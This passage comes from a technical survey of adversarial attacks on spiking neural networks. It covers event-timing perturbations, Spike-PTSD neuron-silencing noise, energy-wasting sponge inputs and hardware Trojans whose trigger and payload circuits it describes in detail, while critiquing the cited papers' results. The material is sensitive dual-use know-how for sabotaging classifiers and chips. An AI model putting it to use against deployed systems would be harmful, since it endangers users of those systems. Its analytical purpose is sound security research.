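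Both attacks compute new noise for each recording. Raptis and Stratigopoulos also present a universal attack, which produces one reusable patch. An attacker can prepare this patch without knowing what the camera will record.

### Moving events in time

A spiking neuron responds to the timing of its inputs as well as their number. Suppose the example neuron has an input of weight 0.6 that fires at steps 1 and 4. The first spike's contribution has decayed to 0.437 by step 4, and the second spike raises the potential to 1.037, so the neuron fires. If the second spike comes at step 5, the potential reaches only 0.994 and the neuron does not fire.

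Yu and colleagues based an attack on this property. The attacker can move events in time but can't create, delete or merge them, so each pixel still produces the same total number of events. A check based on event counts over the whole recording would not detect the attack.

The calculation assigns each event a set of probabilities over possible new times. The probabilities vary smoothly, so the attacker can calculate gradients for them. At every iteration the attacker also converts them into a valid timetable, placing the most probable moves first and skipping any that would put two events in the same position or exceed the budget. The network processes this timetable, while the gradient comes from the smooth version based on the probabilities. When the attacker used the smooth version for both, the attack's success rate in one test on DVS Gestures fell from 98.5% to 84.3%.

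The table gives success rates for three networks on binary DVS Gestures recordings. Yu and colleagues report that 4,000 moved events are 2.45% of the spikes, so 1,000 would be about 0.6% and 2,000 about 1.2%.

| Network | 1,000 events moved | 2,000 events moved | 4,000 events moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 27.7% | 67.9% | 98.5% |
| VGGSNN | 55.8% | 87.2% | 98.9% |
| SpikingResformer | 43.8% | 90.9% | 99.2% |

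According to the paper's summary, the attack succeeds over 90% of the time after moving fewer than 2% of the spikes. Only the first two of the table's three budgets are below 2%, and only SpikingResformer exceeds 90% at either. The other networks may need more moves to reach that level.

Recordings that keep the number of events in each bin were harder to attack than binary recordings. On VGGSNN, moving 2,000 events succeeded in 40.7% of cases, and it took 8,000 to reach 95.9%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on binary recordings learns to depend on whether a bin contains any events, so moving one event can switch a feature on or off. Event counts change the network's internal values more gradually.

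Yu and colleagues also argue that their attack is realistic because event cameras have timing errors. But their time bins are very coarse. Splitting a six-second gesture recording into ten equal bins makes each bin 0.6 seconds long, whereas event cameras record times in microseconds. A small timing error can move an event into the next bin only if the event is close to the boundary. The attack isn't limited to such events, so natural timing errors could produce only some of its moves, while an attacker who controls the data stream could make all of them.

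### Attacks on chips and through cameras

All these success rates come from software networks, but Büchel and colleagues also ran a network on a convolutional neuromorphic chip and confirmed that their manipulated recordings worked there. To their knowledge, this was the first demonstration of such an attack directly on neuromorphic hardware.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos have since reported a demonstration on Intel's Loihi in *Adversarial vulnerability of neuromorphic processors demonstrated on Loihi chip*, a paper for a September 2026 conference. They cite it in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), but the citation doesn't include a success rate or the size of the input change, so it can't show whether the chip was as vulnerable as the simulated networks. The Loihi energy figures in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* are also estimated from simulation, by multiplying the number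 of operations by a published value for energy per operation.

That paper describes a different attack, which makes the network use more energy without changing the predicted class, but its running times are relevant here. On an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre processor, finding the best noise took an average of 4.6 seconds for an N-MNIST recording and about four minutes for a gesture recording. An attack that only has to change the class may be faster because it can stop at the first wrong answer. The attacker would still have to read the recording and finish the calculation before the classifier needed the input.

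Noise prepared in advance avoids this delay. For their universal energy attack, Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest a fixed light source in the camera's view, stuck pixels or a tampered sensor driver. Büchel and colleagues developed patches that steer the network towards a chosen class without prior knowledge of the recording. *Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* describes specially designed light pulses that disrupt the timing of an event camera's output. With these methods, the attacker doesn't need access to the classifier while it runs, but may still need a copy of the network to design effective noise.

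### Do spiking networks resist computed noise better?

Liang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that spiking networks are more robust to computed noise than conventional ones. Thresholds that absorb small disturbances could explain this, but so could attacks with poor gradients. Attacking the same network with better gradients is one way to tell these explanations apart.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, did this with networks that developers would expect to be hard to attack, because they had learned from manipulated examples (adversarial training). Their method gives every neuron its own surrogate curve at each time step and for each input. The sharpness of the curve is

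α = ω/M

where M is a running average of the distance between the neuron's potential and its threshold. It updates at every iteration of the attack. The constant ω controls how much gradient the attacker is willing to lose in exchange for accuracy. (The full version also lowers α slightly when the distance varies a lot.)

In one of the paper's settings, ω is about 3.07 for the arctangent surrogate. A neuron whose potential is on average 0.063 from the threshold then gets an α of about 49, which makes its surrogate curve very sharp. A neuron 0.8 away gets an α of about 3.8. Its slope at that distance is 0.079, twelve times what the sharp curve would give there, so the attack can still use that neuron.

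Wang and colleagues combined these gradients with a new version of PGD that adjusts the step size for each pixel and stores the direction of earlier steps. The table compares their attack with Auto-PGD, a standard attack that adjusts its step size automatically, run with the training surrogate. All the networks are adversarially trained, and the budget is 8/255.

| Network and data | Standard attack | New attack |
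|---|---|---|
| LIF neurons, CIFAR-10 | 75.38% | 88.44% |
| LIF neurons, CIFAR-100 | 88.22% | 93.19% |
| LIF neurons, CIFAR10-DVS | 36.10% | 49.10% |
| Parallel spiking neurons, CIFAR-10 | 78.49% | 98.56% |
| LIF neurons with Poisson encoding, CIFAR-10 | 59.55% | 62.84% |

The gradients contributed more to the attack's success than the new step rule. In the first row, replacing only the surrogate raised success from 75.38% to 84.06%, while changing only the step rule lowered it slightly, to 75.11%. The clearest example of poor gradients making a network look robust is the parallel spiking neuron, a model without a reset or a fixed threshold. It seemed to resist the standard attack more than a fifth of the time, but almost all of that resistance disappeared with better gradients.

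Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. The attack success rates they report may still be too low, since success kept rising slightly even after 1,000 iterations.

Wang and colleagues also contradict Lun and colleagues on the potential-dependent surrogate. On the first network in the table, it reached only 69.31% with Auto-PGD, less than the training surrogate. Wang and colleagues attribute its earlier advantage to tests of only ten iterations, which favour methods that make fast initial progress. The number of iterations may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different architectures and Lun and colleagues used a smaller noise budget in adversarial training. The disagreement matters little for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with direct encoding, because iterative attacks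 with either surrogate succeeded in at least 98% of cases at 8/255 in the tests by Lun and colleagues.

None of this directly refutes Liang and colleagues' claim, because Wang and colleagues didn't test conventional networks. A fair comparison is difficult even with identical attack settings, because the attacker can calculate a conventional network's gradient accurately but can only approximate a spiking network's. The same number of steps therefore produces a weaker attack on the spiking network. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) addresses this by trying several surrogates against each spiking network. One of its networks kept 26.51% accuracy under an attack based on firing rates but only 19.65% under the combined attack.

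Lun and colleagues cite earlier work in which converted networks were more vulnerable than directly trained ones, so a result for one kind may not apply to the other.

Poisson encoding is the best remaining candidate for real resistance. Even the most successful attack on the Poisson-encoded CIFAR-10 network, an older method that combines firing rates with spike timing, reached only 63.60%. The encoding's random spikes may interfere with computed noise, as Liu and colleagues suggested. But they also make gradients harder to estimate, and Wang and colleagues ran only 50 iterations on this network instead of 100. The network was also less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 71.81% compared with 78.69% for direct encoding.

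## Input noise aimed at chosen neurons

An attacker can compute input noise that makes particular neurons fire more or stop firing, instead of targeting only the network's final output. Spike-PTSD, an attack published in 2026, does this and changes the predicted class of almost every image or recording in many of its tests. However, it often silences nearly all the active neurons in a layer, so these results are weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by controlling only a few neurons.

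### Controlling one neuron through its input

The example neuron (threshold 1, λ = 0.9, one input of weight 0.20 that fires at every step) normally fires at steps 7 and 14. If an attacker removes the input spike at step 7, the potential drops to 0.843 instead of crossing the threshold. It then rises to 0.959 at step 8 and 1.063 at step 9, so the first output spike comes two steps late. The neuron still fires twice in 20 steps.

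Removing every second input spike silences the neuron for all 20 steps, because the potential never exceeds 0.925. In a longer run, the potential would keep rising slowly and the neuron would fire at step 29.

The last two rows of the table give the neuron a second input, with weight 0.10, that is normally silent.

| Change to the input | Output spikes at steps | Spikes in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
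| None | 7, 14 | 2 |
| Spike at step 7 removed | 9, 16 | 2 |
| Spikes at steps 7, 9, 11 and 13 removed | 14 | 1 |
| Every second spike removed | none | 0 |
| One extra spike on the second input at step 1 | 7, 14 | 2 |
| One extra spike on the second input at step 6 | 6, 13, 20 | 3 |

Removing an input spike has the most effect at the step where the neuron would otherwise fire, because the effect of an earlier removal partly leaks away. With ideal timing, the attacker can silence the neuron with eight removals instead of ten. The effect of an extra input spike at step 1 also leaks away too soon to matter, but an extra spike at any step from 2 to 6 adds an output spike.

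*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* gives a formula for how easily a small disturbance changes a neuron's output at a given step. If the disturbance is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probability of a change is

P = Φ(−|V − θ|/σ)

where θ is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.05, the probability for the example neuron is about 0.02% at step 5, 10% at step 6 and 19% at step 7. An attacker who can choose the moment would therefore concentrate on the last two.

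In a real network, the attacker can rarely add or remove a hidden neuron's input spikes directly. They have to change the pixels so that neurons in earlier layers fire differently, and those neurons also feed many others. Small pixel changes have little effect on a single neuron in the first layer. Suppose the example neuron receives 27 directly encoded colour values, as from a filter of 3 × 3 pixels, each with a weight of 0.08 or −0.08, and their weighted sum is 0.20. Changing each value by at most 2/255 can lower this sum only to 0.183, and the neuron still fires twice, at steps 8 and 16. Raising the sum as far as the same limit allows adds one spike. Noise this small can silence neurons deep in a network only if many small shifts add up from layer to layer.

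### How Spike-PTSD selects and drives neurons

In *Spike-PTSD*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) named their attack after post-traumatic stress disorder, in which some brain regions are overactive and others underactive. By analogy, the attack tries to make selected neurons either fire constantly or stay silent. The method is an ordinary gradient attack with an extra term in its loss.

The attack is white-box. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker has uploaded the network to a public model platform or downloaded it from one, and so can record every neuron's spikes. An attacker who downloads the network also has its test data. The attack has four steps.

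1. Choose a layer. The attacker runs the test data through the network and excludes any layer whose spikes have vanished. Among the rest, they choose by computing time or success rate.
2. Choose neurons in that layer. For a targeted attack, these are the neurons linked to the desired class. For an untargeted attack, they are the neurons that fire more often than the layer's average.
3. Set a firing goal. In a targeted attack the selected neurons should fire at every step, and in an untargeted attack they should never fire.
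4. Optimise the input with FGSM or PGD, the gradient methods described in the previous section, within a fixed limit on the change to each value.

If rᵢ is the share of time steps at which selected neuron i fires, and n is the number of selected neurons, the two objectives are

untargeted: maximise L(correct class) − (1/n) Σ rᵢ²

targeted: minimise L(desired class) + (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − 1)²

L is the usual classification loss for the class in brackets. By default both terms have equal weight.

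The example neuron fires at two of 20 steps, so its rate is 0.1. It contributes 0.01 to the sum if the goal is silence and 0.81 if the goal is constant firing. Because the differences are squared, neurons furthest from the goal have the most influence on the direction of the attack. The goal may be impossible to reach. The example neuron would need an input of at least 1 at every step to fire constantly, but its only connection supplies 0.20.

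As Jin and colleagues write the rule, a neuron is linked to a class if it fires at all for a test input that the network assigns to that class. It doesn't have to fire more for this class than for others, so a neuron that responds to every image would be linked to every class. They still report that the selected neurons are only a small fraction of the active neurons in the layer.

They also use this rule to choose the target class, favouring classes that rely on spikes in the chosen layer. Their main results give one target class per network, such as class 6 for one CIFAR-10 network and class 8 for another. In a separate test on the event-camera datasets, they tried several target classes, and success rose with more iterations for all of them.

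### Success with direct and Poisson encoding

Jin and colleagues tested four network architectures on six datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) contain ordinary images. CIFAR10-DVS, N-MNIST and DVS Gestures contain event-camera recordings, which the researchers converted into frames. The attack ran for 15 iterations of PGD and could change each input value by at most 2/255. The results are averages over 20 runs.

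The table shows a selection. The last column gives the highest untargeted success rate among three earlier attacks with the same limits.

| Network and data | Encoding | Targeted | Untargeted | Best earlier attack, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Direct | 99.82% | 99.13% | 88.47% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Poisson | 90.66% | 56.23% | 30.07% |
| VGG16, SVHN | Direct | 97.82% | 99.86% | 63.36% |
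| VGG16, SVHN | Poisson | 91.67% | 42.28% | 27.02% |
| VGG, N-MNIST | Event frames | 99.60% | 99.59% | 2.28% |
| ResNet-19, N-MNIST | Event frames | 92.13% | 72.34% | 2.12% |

Seventeen of the paper's 32 reported success rates exceed 99%, although its summary claims rates above 99% across its datasets, encodings and models. None of the 17 are for Poisson encoding, where untargeted success was between 42% and 56%.

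A change of 2/255 alters a Poisson-encoded pixel's probability of firing by less than one percentage point at each step, so the high targeted rates are surprising and the low untargeted rates are not. Untargeted attacks should be at least as easy as targeted ones, because any image pushed into the target class from another class is also misclassified. On the Poisson-encoded CIFAR-10 network, the targeted attack must have produced wrong answers for at least 80% of the images, even if its success rate includes the tenth that already belonged to the target class. An attacker who wanted any wrong answer would therefore do better to use the targeted attack. The untargeted rate of 56.23% reflects the weakness of silencing neurons in this network and doesn't show how well Poisson encoding resists attack.

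The targeted comparison with earlier attacks also looks unreliable. The attack by Lun and colleagues changed 62.87% of the predictions for the directly encoded ResNet-18 but had a targeted success rate of 0%. If its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the nine other classes, about 7% of the images would have been assigned to the target class by chance. Perhaps the targeted version of that attack pushed images away from the target class. The results may also contain a copying error, because the targeted rates for ResNet-19 on N-MNIST and on DVS Gestures are both exactly 92.13%.

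An attacker can add or remove a whole event in an event-camera recording but not 2/255 of one, and Jin and colleagues don't describe rounding their changes to whole events. Their success rates on these recordings therefore apply to an attacker who can alter the frames inside the software, and aren't comparable with those of the sparse dynamic attack, which flips whole events. Jin and colleagues suggest that hardware Trojans or manipulated sensor streams could cause similar changes in firing on a chip, but they ran all their experiments on graphics processors.

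### Does it matter which neurons the attack silences?

Jin and colleagues removed each term of the loss in turn. In the untargeted attack, the firing term alone reached a success rate of 97.43%, so the attacker can ignore the correct class during the optimisation and only try to silence the selected neurons. The targeted attack needed both terms, which together reached 98.07%, while one alone reached 7.7% and the other 15.87%.

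Silencing the selected neurons is enough to make the network misclassify its input, but activating neurons linked to a class does not by itself make the network predict that class. The attacker also needs the classification loss to steer activity in the layers between those neurons and the output.

The selection is too broad for the ablation to show that the selected neurons are special. Jin and colleagues justify this selection by comparing the share of neurons that fire above the average rate with the share of the layer's spikes that those neurons produce.

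| Network and data | Share of neurons selected | Share of spikes they produce |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-19, N-MNIST | 8.8% | about 100% |
| ResNet-19, CIFAR10-DVS | 15.9% | about 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 18.8% | about 100% |
| VGG, DVS Gestures | 31.5% | 99.7% |
| VGG16, SVHN | 38.1% | 90.6% |
| VGG, CIFAR10-DVS | 46.0% | about 100% |

The share of spikes is always larger than the share of neurons because neurons above the average each produce more than the average number of spikes. The researchers take this as significant, but it is true of any layer whose neurons don't all fire at the same rate.

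The table shows more about the size of the selection. When the selected neurons produce about 100% of the spikes, they include practically every neuron that fires. This happens easily in a sparse layer. Suppose a layer of ten neurons runs for four steps, and one neuron fires once, another fires three times and the other eight stay silent. The average rate is 0.1, and both active neurons are above it, with rates of 0.25 and 0.75, so silencing the selected neurons would silence the whole layer.

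In these networks, the untargeted attack is meant to cut off nearly all the information that passes through a layer, so mistakes are unsurprising when it succeeds. Jin and colleagues plotted the firing rates of individual neurons in one network. Under the untargeted attack, most of the selected neurons fired much less or not at all. Under the targeted attack, rates rose strongly for many of the first 50 selected neurons but less for some.

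In one layer of the gesture network, 220,000 neurons were targets, compared with fewer than 50,000 in each of the other layers. Targeted attacks worked slightly better on deeper layers but took longer. The choice of layer made little difference to untargeted attacks.

Jin and colleagues do not report a comparison with equally many randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much the selection rule contributes. In a layer where most neurons are silent, a random selection would contain few active ones, so the comparison should use only neurons that fire. It should also vary the number selected, since the smallest set that still changes the answer would be the best measure of how precisely an attacker needs to aim.

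### Driving a single neuron

No published experiment appears to have used small input noise to target a few chosen hidden neurons and measured the resulting loss of accuracy. Some attacks target a single neuron, but each lacks at least one of these elements.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos also attacked the final answer in their 2025 work on event-camera recordings, by lowering the spike count of the output neuron for the winning class. Venceslai and colleagues used input noise to drive one selected neuron past a set level, but only to trigger faults already hidden in the chip.

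In *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Raptis, Kling and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the most precise control of a hidden neuron. They wanted one neuron to produce a pattern that would never occur in normal use. In a gesture-recognition network, they targeted a neuron in the first layer, which has 16 feature maps of 32 × 32 neurons. The neuron had to alternate between firing and silence over ten steps of one millisecond.

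The search starts from a random input and counts the steps at which the neuron's output differs from the desired pattern. It then follows the gradient to reduce that number to zero. Because each input value must be 0 or 1, the search keeps a continuous version of the input and rounds it before every run through the network. If progress stalls, the search lengthens the input by one step or reduces the number of spikes in the desired pattern. The successful input was 15 milliseconds long and took about two minutes to find. None of the dataset's 1,341 recordings produced the same pattern in that neuron.

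This shows that, under easy conditions, an attacker can set one neuron's output step by step. The input did not have to resemble a real gesture, and the other neurons could fire in any pattern. A first-layer neuron is also easier to control because it receives its spikes directly from the input, while an attacker can reach a deeper neuron only through the layers before it. The input was not meant to cause a wrong answer.

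To estimate how much one neuron can matter, Raptis and colleagues forced each neuron in turn to fire constantly or stay silent, without using the input, and tested the network on the full dataset each time. A neuron counts as critical if its fault makes the network misclassify at least one input that it had classified correctly. The third network in the table classifies spoken digits from the Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD) dataset.

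| Network | Neurons | Critical when silent | Critical when always firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 1,790 | 74% | 89% |
| DVS Gestures | 25,099 | 10% | 91% |
| Spoken digits (SHD) | 404 | 97% | 100% |

These percentages count a neuron even if attacking it causes only one error, so they overstate how many neurons are worth attacking. The largest drop in accuracy in each layer is a better guide, and it always came from a neuron that fired constantly. In the gesture network, the worst neuron in the first layer lowered accuracy by 69 percentage points, and the worst in the third lowered it by 77, to the level of guessing. In the N-MNIST network, the worst neurons in the first three layers lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, but one in the fourth lowered it by 89.

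An attack on one neuron would therefore do more damage by making it fire constantly than by silencing it, whereas untargeted Spike-PTSD silences many neurons. The two results are consistent if the network can usually tolerate the loss of one neuron but not of a whole layer. It is unknown whether small input noise could make a critical neuron fire at every step. These experiments forced the neuron to do so, and an input that only raised its firing rate could do much less harm.

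### Sponge attacks

An attacker can also waste energy with a sponge attack, which uses an input that raises the firing of as many neurons as possible without changing the network's answer. Spiking networks are natural targets because a neuromorphic chip does most of its work when spikes arrive. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes an early attack by Krithivasan and colleagues, who found that running time depends mainly on fetching weights and membrane potentials from memory. The chip fetches these values each time a spike reaches a neuron. Sorrentino and colleagues point out that the extra energy or time this takes depends on the hardware.

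Krithivasan and colleagues worked with ordinary images converted into random spikes, and increased the number of spikes in the network by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5. Raptis and Stratigopoulos extended the idea to binary event data in 2026. Their loss has three terms. The main one is

Σ max(0, T − sᵢ)

where T is the number of time steps, sᵢ is the number of spikes from neuron i, and the sum runs over every neuron in the network. The example neuron, with two spikes in 20 steps, would add 18 to the sum. The goal is constant firing, as in targeted Spike-PTSD, but for all neurons instead of a selected group. Another term, the reciprocal of the original class's spike count, keeps that class's output neuron firing. The last one discourages changes to the input.

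They measured computation in synaptic operations, so a spike from a neuron with 100 outgoing connections counts as 100 operations. The table shows the results when the attacker computes new noise for each recording.

| Data | Input positions changed | Spikes | Synaptic operations | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 5,494 (0.8%) | 1.87 times | 1.50 times | 99.5% |
| Spoken digits (SHD) | 2,167 (1.2%) | 1.80 times | 1.61 times | 99.9% |
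| DVS Gestures | 54,569 (0.11%) | 2.46 times | 2.60 times | 98.5% |

A network can thus produce more than twice as many spikes and still give almost the same answers, provided that the attack keeps the original class as the highest-scoring one.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos also computed one fixed pattern of flips for each dataset, which an attacker could apply to every recording in it. They left out the term that protects the original class, because the class varies between recordings and the term's gradients therefore largely cancel. The pattern increased synaptic operations by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24. The network kept its original prediction for 91% of N-MNIST recordings and 89% of gestures. It did so for only 73% of spoken digits, so that attack would be hard to hide from anyone who checks the predictions.

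Raptis and Stratigopoulos say that the fixed pattern achieves 43–74% of the spike inflation of the individually computed noise. They compare total spike counts, which include the spikes the network produces without any attack. The fixed pattern adds about 45% as many spikes as the individually computed noise for N-MNIST, 41% for spoken digits and 3% for gestures.

The fixed pattern adds little energy use in absolute terms. For the gesture network on Intel's Loihi, it adds an estimated 0.8 millijoules per recording to the normal 9. At one recording per second, this comes to about 7 watt-hours a year, roughly half the capacity of a phone battery. Noise computed individually for each recording would add about 13 millijoules, but the attacker could not compute it fast enough for a live camera.

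An attacker with access to the stored parameters can make the network waste energy without changing the input. Raptis and Stratigopoulos cite EOS, a 2024 attack in which Yang and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip a few bits in the neurons' firing thresholds. The flips lower the thresholds, so the neurons fire more readily on every input.

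## Input patterns that switch on hidden weight faults

An attacker who can tamper with a chip before it reaches its buyer can combine input noise with weight faults. The attacker hides a small circuit in the chip that monitors one chosen neuron and corrupts the network when that neuron fires in an unusual way. The attacker then triggers the circuit with an input that makes the neuron fire this way. Until then, the classifier works normally.

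A hidden circuit of this kind is a hardware Trojan. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) divides it into a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which does the damage. Design houses, factories, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and makers of design software all contribute to a modern chip, and any of them could insert a Trojan. The trigger condition is rare, so the infected chip still passes normal functional tests.

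Two published attacks apply this idea to spiking networks. NeuroAttack, by Venceslai and colleagues, flips bits in the stored weights. The Trojan that Raptis and colleagues presented in 2025 makes one neuron fire constantly without changing the weights.

### From input pattern to inverted bits

The attacker in NeuroAttack works somewhere in the supply chain and knows the network's structure and all its parameters. The attack has five steps.

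1. Choose the weight bits to corrupt, using the gradient-guided search described earlier.
2. Add an inverter and a multiplexer to each of these bits. The inverter supplies the opposite bit, and the multiplexer, a switch between two signals, normally passes on the original.
3. Choose a layer, and in it the neuron whose incoming weights have the largest sum of absolute values.
4. Compute an input pattern that raises this neuron's output.
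5. Set a threshold slightly below the output that the pattern produces. When the neuron exceeds it, a comparator switches all the multiplexers, and the network computes with the inverted bits.

In a spiking network, a counter adds up the chosen neuron's spikes and passes the total to the comparator. The counter resets to zero for each new input.

The selection rule in step 3 picks the neuron whose weighted sum an attacker can change the most. If each input to a neuron can change by at most d, the weighted sum can change by at most d·Σ|w|. In a convolutional layer, all neurons that use the same filter have the same weights, so the rule selects a filter but doesn't determine the neuron's position. In the thesis behind the paper, *Fault-Injection and Neural Trojan Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks*, Venceslai (2020) suggests placing the pattern near the border of MNIST images. The pixels there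 are usually dark, so clean and modified images should produce very different outputs.

To compute the pattern, the attacker starts from a random image and keeps only the pixels that influence the neuron. Gradient descent then adjusts these pixels to reduce (100 − a)², where a is the neuron's output. The output never comes close to 100 (in one network it reached only 0.21), but the high target keeps the gradient pushing the output upwards. A limit on pixel brightness keeps the pattern faint. The attacker can paste the pattern over part of an image or add it to the image as noise.

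### How often the pattern sets off the trigger

Venceslai and colleagues tested the trigger on 10,000 images, each with and without the pattern. The second column shows the neuron's output for the random starting image and the finished pattern.

| Network and layer | Neuron's output | Threshold | Clean images above threshold | Modified images above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, first convolutional | 0.04 → 0.21 | 0.11 | 0 | 10,000 |
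| LeNet, MNIST, second convolutional | 0.08 → 1.56 | 1.46 | 5 | 7,585 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, first | 0.05 → 1.21 | 1.11 | 15 | 9,904 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, first | 0.02 → 0.23 | 0.13 | 4 | 10,000 |

These figures measure how often the neuron crossed the threshold, not how often the network gave a wrong answer. Venceslai and colleagues measured the damage from flipped bits in a separate experiment, and they report no accuracy for a network with both the trigger and the payload active.

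The result for LeNet's first layer is perfect because each neuron there receives input from only 5 × 5 pixels. If a stamp covers all 25, the neuron's input is the same whatever the rest of the image contains.

A neuron in the second layer depends on a region of 14 × 14 pixels, a quarter of the image. The pattern for this neuron was much more visible and overlapped the digit. The attacker also has less direct control because the neuron receives its input from first-layer neurons, and a pixel change that helps one may hinder another. Venceslai and colleagues measured the average gradient of the neuron's output with respect to the pixels under the pattern. It was 2.21 × 10⁻⁵ for the first-layer neuron and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the second-layer one, about 16 times smaller.

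This average may overstate the effect of depth because positive and negative gradients cancel out. The pattern raised the second-layer neuron's output far more than the first-layer neuron's. The thresholds also make the comparison uneven, because each is 0.1 below the output that the pattern reached. The first-layer neuron could lose almost half of that output and still set off the Trojan, while the second-layer neuron could lose only 6%. With a lower threshold, more than 7,585 modified images would probably have set off the Trojan, but more clean images might have too.

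In the fully connected network, even a first-layer neuron depends on all 784 pixels. A 5 × 5 pixel stamp in the corner worked badly because many clean images also drove the neuron above the threshold. The result in the table comes from faint noise, with a brightness of at most 0.1, spread over the whole image. Venceslai and colleagues call this noise imperceptible, but according to the thesis, the only test was visual inspection. A change of 0.1 is about 26/255, more than three times the 8/255 limit used in many input attacks.

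Venceslai suggests using a patch on a traffic sign or coloured stickers on the camera outside the laboratory. A sticker on the camera seems more practical because the chosen neuron receives input from a fixed part of the frame. A patch on a sign would cross that small area only briefly, and its apparent size would change as the car approached.

### Which figures come from spiking networks

All the counts in the table come from conventional networks, and the thresholds are continuous activations. Venceslai and colleagues again rely on the match between activations and firing rates to apply both to SNNs.

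The thesis reports one result from a simulated SNN. The target neuron fired at 41 of 50 time steps when the image contained the pattern and stayed silent when it didn't. The thesis describes the image as a traffic sign in the text but as an MNIST image in the caption. The result shows that a pattern can strongly drive a converted neuron, but one image can't show how often the Trojan would fail to respond to its trigger or activate without it.

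The thresholds don't carry over directly either. If an activation of 1 corresponds to a spike at every step, the first-layer threshold of 0.11 becomes 5.5 spikes in 50 steps. The second-layer threshold of 1.46 becomes 73 spikes, more than 50 steps allow. The conversion would have to rescale that layer, and the attacker would have to choose a new threshold and repeat the test.

A spiking network also needs time to set off the trigger. If the counter's threshold is 20 spikes and the 41 spikes are evenly spaced, the neuron reaches the threshold around step 25. The network therefore computes with correct weights for the first half of the run, and output spikes from that half still count towards the answer. A threshold of five spikes would start the fault at about step 7, but would make accidental activation more likely. The experiments with inverted bits don't include this delay, so they may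 overstate the damage to a spiking classifier.

The counter restarts with each input, so the attacker must add the pattern to every image they want the network to misclassify. Input noise alone can often change the network's answer, and Spike-PTSD does this by driving internal neurons without any hidden circuit. NeuroAttack's main advantage is that one prepared pattern can trigger the Trojan on almost any image. An attacker would have to weigh this against the difficulty of tampering with the chip.

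### The cost in transistors

Venceslai and colleagues estimate two transistors for each inverter and 16 for each multiplexer. Thirty inverted bits therefore need 540 transistors, and the four bits for the CIFAR-10 network need 72. These figures leave out the comparator and, in an SNN, the counter. The paper's formula for the counter is

6(N − 2) + 16N

The paper describes N as the number the counter counts up to, which would give 1,088 transistors for a run of 50 steps. But the second term allows 16 transistors for each of N flip-flops, which store one bit each, and a counter needs only six flip-flops to count to 50. With N = 6, the formula gives 120 transistors, so the total for 30 bits would be 660, plus the comparator.

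These are calculations, not measurements from a circuit. In the thesis, Venceslai considers the overhead small compared with the size of an accelerator but not negligible, because sophisticated tests can detect small additions. He therefore proposes a version with less overhead. Its detector has one transistor, a capacitor and a resistor. Each spike charges the capacitor, and the charge leaks away through the resistor, much as in a LIF neuron. The trigger signal turns on when enough spikes arrive close together.

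The version that needs less hardware also omits the multiplexers. An SRAM cell holds a bit in two inverters that feed each other, and the attacker disconnects the input of one inverter from the other and connects it to the trigger signal instead. This adds no transistors to the cell, but it breaks the feedback, so the cell can no longer store a bit, a drawback the thesis doesn't discuss. The cell returns to one value while the trigger is off and to the other while it is on, so any new weight that needs the opposite of the trigger-off value there would be wrong even before the trigger turns on.

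### A Trojan that makes one neuron fire constantly

Raptis and colleagues build the trigger and payload around a single neuron. The trigger is an exact spike pattern rather than a high spike count. A ten-bit register holds the neuron's output over the last ten time steps, and a few logic gates compare it with the stored pattern. When they match, a latch turns on and the neuron fires at every step from then on, whatever input it receives. The gesture-network experiment in the previous section was a search for this trigger. In that experiment, an input made one neuron alternate between firing and silence.

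In an analog neuron, the payload is a switch that holds one transistor on, so that current keeps charging the capacitor. In a digital chip, spikes usually travel over shared connections as the address of the neuron that fired. The payload sends a false spike with the Trojan neuron's address after the real spikes of each time step have passed. The other neurons in the same core keep working normally.

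A constantly firing neuron adds its outgoing weight to every neuron it feeds at every step, so those neurons behave as if they had gained a permanent bias, even though the attack does not alter any weight. If the example neuron receives this input through its usual weight of 0.20, it will fire every seventh step even if all its other inputs are silent.

Raptis and colleagues estimated the damage in three simulated SNNs by forcing each neuron in turn to fire constantly. The worst first-layer neuron lowered the gesture network's accuracy by 69 percentage points, and the worst fourth-layer neuron lowered the N-MNIST network's accuracy by 89. In the spoken-digit network, which is normally 76.59% accurate, the worst neuron in each layer lowered accuracy by between 66 and 72 points. The researchers computed a triggering input only for the gesture network. In one recording, the Trojan changed that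 network's answer from a clockwise movement of the left arm to a wave of the right hand.

They also built the Trojan into a working spiking accelerator on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits. The accelerator runs a network that recognises the four suits of playing cards from event-camera recordings. Once the Trojan was activated, the network classified every card as hearts, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 25%, the same as guessing.

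The dormant Trojan added 62 lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic blocks, to the clean design's 44,704, an increase of 0.138%. Power rose from 3.516 to 3.517 watts, or 0.028%. This difference is one unit in the last reported digit, so the increase is tiny, but its exact size can't be determined from these figures. The added logic and power would stay the same in a larger network because the Trojan surrounds only one neuron.

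This is much stronger evidence than NeuroAttack's because the network was spiking and the circuit was built, although on an FPGA rather than a finished neuromorphic chip. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, research on hardware Trojans in neuromorphic systems relies mainly on simulation and isolated prototypes.

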